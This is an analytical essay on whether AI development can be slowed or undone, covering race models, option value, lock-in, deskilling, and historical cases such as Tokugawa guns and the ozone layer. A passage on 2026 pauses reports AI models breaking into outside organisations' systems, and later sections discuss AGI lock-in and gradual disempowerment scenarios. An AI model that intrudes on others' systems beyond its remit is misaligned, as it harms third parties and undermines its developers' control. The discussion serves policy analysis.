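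The dilemma assumes that serious effects stay hidden until a technology is in wide use, and that wide use makes the technology hard to change. Neither is always true. People foresaw that criminals would use AI to write convincing fraudulent messages, and a company can change a model on its own servers even when millions of people use it. The dilemma also assumes that somebody can control the technology early on. If Dafoe is right about competition, control may be difficult at that stage too.

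Collingridge replied that decision-makers who cannot predict a technology's effects should prefer technologies that remain easy to correct. Another reply is to prepare protection in advance. Dafoe notes that engineers could in principle have invented the seat belt before the car. He thinks this strategy, called differential technological development, is important but doubts that it is often feasible. It requires finding two technical paths that would both work and predicting which will have better consequences. That prediction is hard because of the ignorance Collingridge described, though it is easier when the danger is obvious, as with fast vehicles, than when it comes from millions of people changing their habits.

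### A race between two developers

A simple game shows how competition can lead two developers to race even when both fully understand the danger. Developers A and B each choose either to restrain their work for safety or to race. The table lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so game theorists say it dominates. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. A promise to restrain does not help, because a developer gains a point by breaking it.

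A penalty can make restraint the better choice. If an authority takes *p* points from anyone who races, racing is worth 4 − *p* against a restrained rival and 1 − *p* against a racing one, so restraint is better in both cases if *p* is greater than 1. But the authority also has to catch enough of the racers. If the penalty is 2 and the authority catches 40 per cent of racers, a racer loses 0.8 points on average, which is too little. If it catches 60 per cent, the average loss is 1.2 points and restraint is the better choice.

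Verification can work without an authority if the developers interact repeatedly. Suppose each holds back until it discovers that the other is racing, and then races for good. Let *d* be the chance that the contest continues for another round. A developer that always holds back averages 3 points a round. One that races and can hide it for only one round gets 4 points in that round and 1 in each later round, which averages 4 − 3*d* when each round is weighted by its chance of happening. Holding back does at least as well as racing if *d* is at least one third.

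Restraint is harder to sustain when cheating is detected slowly. If the cheat stays hidden for *k* rounds, restraint is worthwhile only if *d* raised to the power *k* is at least one third. With *d* at 0.8, the developers can tolerate a delay of four rounds (0.410) but not five (0.328). If a single breakthrough could settle the contest, there may be no later round in which to respond.

The result depends on invented payoffs. If racing carried a high enough risk of an accident that ruined the racer too, the payoff of 4 could fall below 3. Each developer would then prefer to hold back as long as it trusted the other to do the same, so reassurance would be enough for both to hold back. The payoffs also cover only the two developers, so a race that suited both could still be bad for the public.

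### The number of rivals and what they know

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of decisive contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The teams also have a degree of enmity, *e*, and at *e* = 1 a team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

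If *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. If they know everyone's capability, the leading team chooses its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1. It dares not be more careful, because the second team could then overtake it by cutting its own precautions. With more teams, the leader is usually less far ahead. The average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1). Setting *μ* and *e* both to 1 gives these chances of disaster:

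| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Adding rivals makes disaster more likely in both columns, and so does giving teams more knowledge. A team that learns it is barely ahead gives up nearly all its precautions, and the extra caution of teams with a big lead does not make up for this. The percentages depend on the assumed level of enmity, so they are not forecasts. Halving the enmity would reduce the risk for two uninformed teams from 50 per cent to zero.

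The finding about knowledge and the case for verification can both hold because they concern different information. Inspectors help when they show that a rival is keeping its promise. They may do harm if they also show how close the rival is, since this model has no agreement to enforce. A good inspection scheme would therefore report a company's conduct while revealing no more than necessary about its models' capabilities.

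### Pauses and pledges in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy in a way that resembled the behaviour of the leading team in that model, which can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), a new version of the policy dropped the pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One company's policy cannot confirm the model, but it is direct evidence that a developer thought its rivals limited how cautious it could be.

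Later events fit the two-developer game less well, because companies stopped some of their work without waiting for anyone else. In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both companies had found that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

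The most likely explanation is that the incidents changed the incentives. A developer whose agents attack other companies may face lawsuits, investigations and frightened customers, so carrying on can hurt it more than stopping. These pauses show that one firm can halt its own training quickly when it sees a reason. They are weak evidence that it could do so for long while its rivals kept working, because the August pauses lasted only weeks and covered only some kinds of training.

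Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. ANI reported that Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and that Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to match it. A company can adopt the first step, a form of verification, by itself. The other two need rivals to agree, but ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

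On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor may raise the chance of catching a company that breaks its word, but without a legal penalty the company risks only its reputation. The measures also concern how carefully each company works more than how fast. None of the signatories is Chinese, so the accord does little about competition from China, the competitor that American opponents of regulation mention most.

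By early October, individual firms had shown that they could stop, and several had said they wanted others to slow down with them. Their ability to slow down together is untested, because nobody has yet had to keep an expensive promise while a rival was tempted to break it.

### What the public expects

Many Americans expect companies to build advanced AI and would like them to build it more slowly. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults in September and October 2025. Three quarters thought someone would develop expert-level AI, meaning systems that match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and 15 per cent thought something would prevent it. The figures for superhuman AI were 67 and 23 per cent. Some of those who expected prevention thought technical obstacles would cause it, so even fewer predicted a deliberate decision to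 stop.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that 73 per cent of the same people supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the technology safe. Only 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. Before answering, respondents were told that several companies were already working on such systems, which may have made development seem more certain.

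These expectations did not vary consistently with knowledge of AI. Among people who scored well on questions about what AI can already do, 86 per cent expected expert-level AI, compared with 59 per cent of those who scored badly. But 25 per cent of people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert thought something would prevent it, a share well above the average.

Voters also seem to judge the race differently from the developers in the game, for whom the worst outcome is to show restraint while a rival races. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Voters did value the lead, since a majority in the firm's March 2025 poll had supported keeping it. A government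 that followed these voters would have more room to act alone than the payoffs in the table allow.

What communities do is better evidence of whether a technology can be controlled than polls are, because a majority can be wrong. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reported that over 70 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, while executives at leading laboratories considered it as inevitable as the rise of the internet. It also reported that developers had cancelled a record number of data centres in the first three months of 2026 amid local resistance. Blocking data centres limits the industry's computing power, so residents can slow it even if AI companies do not trust one another, at least until those companies find somewhere else to build.

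Belief in inevitability can still affect the outcome. In the repeated game, a developer that would hold back if its rival did will race if it is sure the rival will race. Executives convinced that nobody can slow AI may therefore pass up an agreement that would have worked. Public surveys cannot measure how often this happens, because the expectations that matter most here are those of the people running the companies.

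## Models of when a change cannot be undone

Even a developer with no rivals would have to decide whether to release a technology before anyone knew its full effects. Economists have studied decisions like this since the 1970s, starting with decisions about wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone this year can still flood it for a reservoir next year, but it cannot get the old valley back after flooding it.

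### What it is worth to wait

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) set out a way to value this difference. The OECD credits Arrow, Fisher and Henry with the concept of quasi-option value, which it defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Many writers shorten the name to option value.

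Suppose a government can allow a new AI system now or one period later. Allowing it now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, the system proves good with probability 0.6, bringing a benefit of 50, or bad with probability 0.4, causing a loss of 70. A government that waits gives up the benefit of 10 but learns whether the system is good or bad before deciding.

If nobody can withdraw the system later, allowing it now is worth 10 + 30 − 28 = 12 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, because the government will allow the system only if it proves good. A government that overlooked the chance to learn would value waiting at only 30 − 28 = 2 and would wrongly allow the system now. Learning raises the value of waiting from 2 to 30, so the option value is 28. The argument for waiting does not assume that the government is averse to risk, because it compares only averages.

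Now suppose the government can withdraw a bad system at a cost of *c*, which replaces the loss of 70. Allowing the system at once is then worth 10 + 30 − 0.4*c*, or 40 − 0.4*c*. This beats waiting only if *c* is below 25. Allowing it at once is worth 36 if *c* is 10, and 20 if *c* is 50. If *c* is above 70, the government does better to keep the bad system, and the value falls back to 12.

For AI, *c* has to include the harm that withdrawal does not repair. A company might lose 5 units by shutting down a model on its own servers. But if the model has already caused 40 units of permanent harm, *c* is 45, and waiting is better. Someone who looks only at how easily a company can switch off its product will therefore underestimate the loss from acting too soon. With an open-weight model, *c* may exceed 70 from the first day, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

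### What it costs to wait

Deploying immediately can be better than waiting, even when deployment is permanent. If the first-period benefit is *b*, irreversible deployment is worth *b* + 2 and waiting is still worth 30, so deploying immediately is better if *b* is greater than 28. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same rule to business investment. A firm should go ahead with an irreversible project only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting.

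The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. If an AI system could diagnose a disease earlier, patients who died while its use was delayed would lose that benefit for good. Deciding whether to wait therefore requires comparing the permanent losses from waiting with those from going ahead, not just showing that a harm is irreversible. In *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argues that a government that tried to take precautions against every risk would have to forbid every step, "including no step at all".

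He still supports precaution in some cases. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) recommends that regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In the example, the government gives up 10 units by waiting, and the option it gets in return is worth 28. But the result depends heavily on *p*, the probability of a bad outcome. Irreversible deployment is better when 70*p* is less than 10, or when *p* is below one seventh (about 14 per cent). Two people who agree on every other number but put *p* at 10 and 20 per cent should make opposite choices.

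The example also measures everything on one scale, so a death and a bankruptcy could both appear in the model as a loss of 70. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when whatever people can do is not enough. Anyone who refuses to put a price on deaths will need another way to decide how much benefit justifies the risk.

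Regulation can also cause permanent losses. The OECD notes that money spent on specialised equipment, such as a fishing fleet, may be impossible to recover if a policy makes the equipment useless. Uncertainty about future law can also deter new work. Gans (2024), an economist writing on AI adoption, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability. A government that later decides it was too strict can change the law, but patients will already have gone without any implants that companies abandoned.

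### Whether waiting teaches anything

The government in the example learns the truth just by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. The assumption is reasonable when researchers can study a system in a laboratory or when another country tries it first, but less so for harms that appear only when millions of people use a product.

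Gans finds that the case for delay depends on this assumption. If regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner, especially if they can reverse it. In the example, a government that learns nothing by waiting can expect only the blind average of 2 in the second period, so even irreversible deployment, at 12, is better than waiting.

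A trial can be better than either. Suppose the government allows the system for one tenth of users, and this is enough to show whether it is good. The first-period benefit falls to 1 and the permanent loss in the bad case falls to 7, but the government can still expand a good system to everyone. The trial is worth 1 + 30 − 2.8 = 28.2, nearly as much as waiting for free information. This works only if a tenth of the users cause about a tenth of the permanent harm. Releasing a model's weights to a small group fails this condition, because one member could share them with everyone else.

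Irreversible choices tend to justify more caution when people expect to learn more later. This irreversibility effect also has exceptions when people choose how much to invest rather than whether to invest. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had thought, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. The arithmetic above is therefore a good guide to a single yes-or-no decision, but a weaker guide to how fast a whole economy should adopt AI.

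### How fast to adopt

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a new technology that many sectors can adopt. It raises productivity but may be misused, and society learns about the risks over time. They find that adoption should start slowly and then speed up. They also find that if the damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that improves faster should be adopted more slowly.

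The invented example suggests one reason why faster improvement can favor waiting, even though people usually treat it as a reason to hurry. Faster improvement increases what the government could lose later without increasing what it gains by starting today. Suppose the system will be twice as powerful in the second period, so that it brings a benefit of 100 or a loss of 140. Waiting is then worth 60, and irreversible deployment is worth only 10 + 60 − 56 = 14. The first-period benefit would have to exceed 56, rather than 28, to justify acting at once.

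The abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* is more cautious than the working paper's. It calls the best path "typically" convex and limits the result about growth to cases where the damage is large.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that unregulated firms adopt inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage. In the example, a firm that bears only half the loss from a bad outcome expects to lose 14 rather than 28. It will deploy if its first-period benefit exceeds 14, so it will go ahead with a benefit of 20 even though society would do better to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that the same regulation for every sector helps but is generally not enough. If misuse does much more damage in banking than in translation, for instance, a tax high enough for banks will hold back translators for little gain.

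Competition can also destroy option value. A firm that waits expects 30 only if its product still has a market in the second period. If a rival has probability *q* of taking the market by then, waiting is worth 30(1 − *q*), and irreversible deployment is better once *q* exceeds 0.6. The firm would then deploy a product that it knew had a 40 per cent chance of proving bad, because doing so would be in its own interest. An agreement to slow down would therefore restore each firm's reason to find out more before committing itself, as well as preventing accidents during the race.

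### How users become locked in

So far *c* has been fixed, but in practice it often rises with use, as in Collingridge's dilemma. The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can happen without anyone planning it. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026), Arthur argued that an inferior product with many users can be more useful to the next customer than a superior one with few. Producers get better at making a popular product and can make it more cheaply in large numbers, and users benefit from having the same product as others.

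Suppose users arrive one at a time and choose between products A and B. A user values A at *a* and B at *b*, and each earlier adopter of a product adds *r* to its value. Someone who prefers A will still choose B if B's lead in users exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If *a* is 10, *b* is 8 and *r* is 0.1, the lead must be greater than 20.

Suppose half of all users have these preferences, the other half have the reverse, and they arrive in random order. At first each person buys what they like, and the lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses. Eventually one product leads by 21, which takes 441 users on average, and from then on everyone chooses it. Nobody can predict the winner at the start, but after that point only outside action can change the result.

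Outside action also becomes more expensive over time, as B's lead grows. When B leads by 100, a newcomer who prefers A gives up 8 by choosing it, so a government could persuade that person with a subsidy of slightly more than 8. When B leads by 1,000, the subsidy has to exceed 98. People who prefer A would each gain 2 if all users moved to A together, but none of them gains by moving alone. Girard, Rio and Couillet (2025), in *Computing, Complexity and Degrowth*, describe similar "ratchet effects" in digital technology and argue that individuals can do little about them on their own.

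The model does not show that lock-in is usually harmful. When preferences are evenly split, B's victory pleases as many users as it disappoints. If 60 per cent prefer A, the chance that B wins by accident is only about 1 in 5,000. Lock-in becomes a serious problem when other people's choices matter much more. With *r* at 1, a lead of 3 is enough to settle the contest, and B wins about 23 per cent of the time despite being the minority's choice. Whether AI products are closer to the 1-in-5,000 case or the 23 per cent case depends on the size of *r*, which would have to be measured.

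The standard example of a bad lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which most typists kept although August Dvorak had patented a supposedly better layout in 1936. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), arguing that the US Navy's wartime study, the best-known evidence for Dvorak's keyboard, was poorly designed and that Dvorak may have been involved in it. A government study in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. If Dvorak's keyboard was hardly better, QWERTY is not an example of a bad lock-in.

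Their objection does not change Arthur's arithmetic, but it requires anyone who claims that a lock-in does harm to show that a better alternative exists and that its advantage is worth the cost of switching. A lock-in may also become harmful later. Users who have the best product today lose option value if they could not afford to switch to a better one that appeared in ten years.

### Delegating without checking

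Hila applies Arthur's idea to how people use AI. A researcher can check each passage an AI system drafts, or accept the drafts unchecked and produce more papers. Hila ranks the payoffs so that a person does best by delegating while others check, and worst by checking while others delegate. The payoffs have the same order in the race between two developers, so everyone delegates, although all would prefer that everyone checked.

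Hila then changes Arthur's formula. The value of delegating to AI becomes the quality of the result divided by the effort it takes, plus *r* for each other person who delegates. Quality falls as more people delegate, because errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. A practice can therefore become more attractive while its results get worse. For example, if each new user lowers quality by 0.1, the effort is 2 and *r* is 0.1, then each new user raises the value to the next by 0.1 − 0.1/2 = 0.05.

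That possibility follows from the formula, but its likelihood depends entirely on assumptions. Hila has no data on the payoffs, on *r* or on how fast quality falls. In the formula, quality declines with every additional user, but the accompanying text allows it to rise at first and fall only beyond some critical number of users. There is no evidence of what that number is.

The lock-in is not permanent in Hila's account either. Delegation may become unstable if undetected errors multiply, and a lasting minority of careful users may prevent everyone from delegating. Employers and governments can also change the incentives through audits, disclosure rules and penalties. For example, if a university rejects papers with invented references, checking becomes worthwhile for each researcher whatever the others do.

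### Losing an ability

People who want to stop relying on AI may find that they can no longer do the work themselves. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a model of this kind of deskilling. *H* is human ability on a scale from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. Ability changes over time at the rate

*α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part of the first equation describes learning. People learn faster if they already have some ability, learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and slow down as they approach full mastery. The small number *ε* allows someone with no ability to start learning again. The second part describes forgetting, which increases with delegation. In a second equation, delegation grows when AI ability, *K*, is higher than human ability, and when other people are delegating.

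As long as *K* is below 1, these equations have two stable outcomes. Either people keep their full ability and delegate nothing, or they have no ability and delegate everything. Which one a society reaches depends on where it starts. Park and colleagues derive this result from the form of the equations, without needing exact parameter values.

Park and colleagues' best-known number is a critical threshold at a *K* of about 0.85, which they conclude from a simulation of 100 people with random variation among them. When *K* was below 0.80, average ability stayed above 0.80. It fell to 0.594 at a *K* of 0.85 and to 0.162 at 0.90. The equations alone produce no sudden drop at 0.85, since the skilled outcome remains stable until *K* reaches 1. In the simulation, random variation pushes people into dependence at lower values of *K*.

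Only some of the numbers in the model rest on data:

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting rate in four fields | from 0.002 a month to 0.047 a session | one observation in each field |
| Learning and forgetting rates in school mathematics | 0.013 and 0.004 | 102 scores from 15 countries, 2003–2022 |
| Share of tasks that AI can do | 0.7 | assumed |
| Strength of social pressure | 0.5 | assumed |
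| Capacity to relearn from nothing (*ε*) | 0.01 | assumed |
| Critical level of AI ability | about 0.85 | simulated |

A formula with one adjustable number will fit a single observation perfectly, so the forgetting rates cannot confirm the model. Some of the observations are also indirect. In aviation, 38 per cent of pilots failed certain tasks, and Park and colleagues treat this as a 38 per cent loss of average ability. The school scores are a better test because the model has to fit many of them with three numbers, and it fits them closely. But nearly all of these scores come from before students had chatbots, and Park and colleagues use internet access as a stand-in for delegation. They accept that the scores cannot establish a cause, and they describe the threshold as a hypothesis from the model.

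Park and colleagues estimate *K* by dividing an AI model's scores on professional and academic tests by those of human experts. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. If the threshold is real, these estimates put AI past the danger point more than three years ago. But Park and colleagues say that their estimates are upper bounds, and an exam score is a poor measure of how much of a lawyer's or doctor's work a system can take over.

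The paper's model also gives only weak support to its claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The paper gives the recovery time as 77.8 time units in one place and about 2,000 in another. With the baseline values of 0.05 for *α* and 0.01 for *ε*, and with no AI in use, ability rises from zero to one half in about 92 units. The figure of 2,000 equals 1/(*αε*), which ignores that learning speeds up as ability returns. Under full delegation and the baseline forgetting rate of 0.03, ability takes about 154 units to fall to 1 per cent, so recovery and loss take similar lengths of time in this model.

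In the model, people stay dependent because the AI is still there. A society that could go without it would slowly relearn, but people who have a more capable machine at hand will go back to delegating. That makes the loss closer to Arthur's lock-in than to an extinction. The equation also assumes that someone can still teach the skill, or that books and recordings can take a teacher's place. If the last practitioners died without leaving either, recovery could take much longer than the equation implies.

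Forced practice helps in the simulation. With *K* at 0.9, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI raises final ability from 0.159 to 0.305, and requiring 40 per cent raises it to 0.528. Frequent AI failures have a similar effect because they make people practise. Practice plausibly preserves skill, but the size of the gains depends on the assumed numbers in the table. Park and colleagues present the 20 per cent requirement, a weekly day without AI, as preserving 92 per cent more ability than the baseline, but it still leaves people with less than a third of full ability.

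### Lock-in for a whole society

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans do. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to fix a set of values or an institution in place for millions of years or longer. Present institutions drift because their members die and successors interpret the founding rules differently. A digital system could keep exact copies of its goals, compare them to correct errors, and restore an earlier version of itself if it began to change. An institution run by such systems could last if no rival were strong enough to overthrow it.

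This argument is about what would be feasible and gives little evidence of how likely anyone is to do it. It assumes that AGI reliably pursues the goals people give it, which developers do not yet know how to guarantee, and that one institution or alliance gains overwhelming power. If both conditions held, the people who chose the AGI's values would control how it was used, but people born afterwards could not undo the effects. Delaying that choice to keep other options open would be very valuable, because a mistake in the values would affect every later generation.

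Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario of "gradual disempowerment" that could happen without anyone choosing it. In Jedlička's summary (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026), AI systems become better than human experts in many connected areas. They replace workers and take over economic decisions, fill culture with machine-made content, and run a state that is efficient but no longer democratic. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the change is effectively irreversible. Each step could look reasonable to the people who took it, as when a ministry replaces a slow office with a faster program.

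In a critique published in August 2026, Jedlička argues that scenarios of this kind leave out most of what societies do when they feel threatened. He finds that Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Kasirzadeh, include only feedback that makes the danger worse. He also cites a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama that explicitly assumes no outside disruption other than limited resources. Because these accounts leave out people who see what is happening and organise against it, they cannot show that such opposition would fail. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may strike or vote for restrictions, and countries may adopt AI at different speeds.

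He is right that a steady slide towards powerlessness is less likely once people can react to it. Some American communities have already reacted by blocking data centres. But being able to resist does not make the process reversible. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and employers would need them less as AI took over their work. People would have to resist effectively before they lost the means to do so. Neither the scenario nor the critique includes a way to measure how much time they would have.

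Jedlička also thinks expectations about AI could cause a crisis before the technology does. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a similar break in society, set off when people expect very advanced AI to arrive soon. Such a break could lead to sensible limits on AI or to violent conflict. This possibility weakens predictions of inevitable decline, but it gives little reason to expect a good outcome.

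"Silicon Boundaries", a concept from the University of Oxford and Theia Finance Labs, borrows from planetary boundaries, the environmental limits beyond which damage may become irreversible. According to Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026), a Silicon Boundary is a threshold where AI's contribution to social instability outweighs its benefits. The researchers consider nine dimensions, including mental health, democratic stability and financial markets, and warn that crossing a boundary could trigger changes from which society cannot recover.

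The definition combines two thresholds, the point where AI's harms exceed its benefits and the point where the damage cannot be undone. AI can do more harm than good while the damage is still easy to repair, as with an irritating product that a company can withdraw. A technology can also be beneficial overall and still cause some permanent losses. Showing that harms had overtaken benefits would therefore not establish that society was near a point of no return.

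Jakob Thomä, who heads Theia Finance Labs, says that the thresholds "are not fixed" and depend on safeguards, institutions and how society responds. The announcement gives no numerical value for any threshold. Allowing the thresholds to move is realistic, but it makes the concept hard to test, because someone could explain any period of calm by saying that the boundary had moved outwards. The three-year research programme includes work on indicators and expert scoring. If the researchers state in advance which measurements would count as crossing a boundary, others can check whether recovery fails beyond it.

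## Historical cases of technologies restrained, abandoned or repaired

Governments have given up several dangerous technologies and tried to repair the damage from others. These cases show which losses people have managed to reverse, though some that are famous as successes turned out not to be.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe cited Japan, which supposedly gave up firearms for two centuries, as an example of a country that resisted military competition. The story comes from *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, who thought it proved that people can control technology. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's reviewer enjoyed the book but doubted, in *A Giant Step Back* (1979), that one unusual case from a closed, feudal country during a long peace could prove this.

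A more serious problem with Perrin's account is that the Japanese kept their guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) reports that Japanese historians dismiss the account because the archives contradict it. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns. The ruler Hideyoshi Toyotomi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons in 1588, but his officials mostly restricted who could carry swords, which distinguished warriors from everyone else. After a great revolt in 1637–38, one local lord confiscated the surviving rebels' guns, but his successor returned them.

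The authorities restricted how people used guns. Villagers could shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops, but under an ordinance of 1610 the government could wipe out a whole village for using weapons in a quarrel over land or water. Villages registered their guns and decided who could have one, and Enomoto describes a man who lost his because the village judged him selfish. Lords and villagers also had an informal understanding not to shoot at each other. These controls worked fairly well until the nineteenth century, when more people lost their land and some of them became outlaws with illegal guns.

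This history supports the control claim better than Perrin's version did, because people kept a dual-use tool and prevented most of its harmful use for a long time, though they did it with collective punishments that few people would accept today. Unlike Perrin's version, this history doesn't support the idea that a country can abandon a useful weapon for 200 years, although Dafoe is still right that American warships ended Japan's isolation. Japan's strict modern gun law began with the Allied occupation after the Second World War. By the end of March 1946, the authorities had confiscated about 780,000 rifles, roughly half of them hunting rifles.

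### Weapons that governments renounced

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Officials doubted that the weapons would be much use in battle, since germs act slowly and drift with the wind. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had reason to fear that poorer countries would copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

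The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned developing or possessing biological weapons but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's senior scientists, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

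The United States could forgo biological weapons without checking whether its rival had done the same, because they added little to its nuclear arsenal. It is much harder to get a rival that wants a weapon to give it up when there is no way to detect cheating.

Some contamination from these weapons has been reversed. The British military spread anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard during tests in the Second World War, and the island stayed closed for decades. The government treated the soil with formaldehyde in 1986 and reopened the island in 1990. The cleanup was possible because the spores were on one small, uninhabited island.

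South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and ordered an end to the programme. Engineers took the bombs apart, and in 1991 South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk told the public about the programme in 1993, and international inspectors checked his account.

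South Africa's nuclear bombs had lost most of their purpose by the time the government gave them up. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the white government wanted to escape its isolation. Some observers suspect that it also did not want to leave the bombs to a Black majority government. A single government controlled the whole programme and could end it. Officials also destroyed many of the programme's papers, but the engineers kept what they had learned and the state kept the highly enriched uranium. South Africa had never used the bombs, so there were few effects to repair.

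### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed harmless when manufacturers began using them in refrigerators and later in spray cans. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that they circulate near the ground for decades without reacting, then rise to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This releases chlorine atoms, each of which destroys ozone repeatedly. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Scientists warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that the layer was thinning dramatically over Antarctica each spring.

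Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every country eventually joined it. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. The first substitutes, hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), also damaged ozone, so manufacturers moved on to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to reduce them too. This should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). At a meeting in July 2026, the treaty's members were still dealing with both substitutes (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

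Once emissions fall, the atmosphere does most of the repair. Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, and the old chemicals slowly break down. By 2025 ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica had fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the hole appeared, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency.)

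Weather makes this progress hard to see from one year to the next. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, whereas the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. The hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its widest. Paul Newman, a leading ozone researcher quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their peak.

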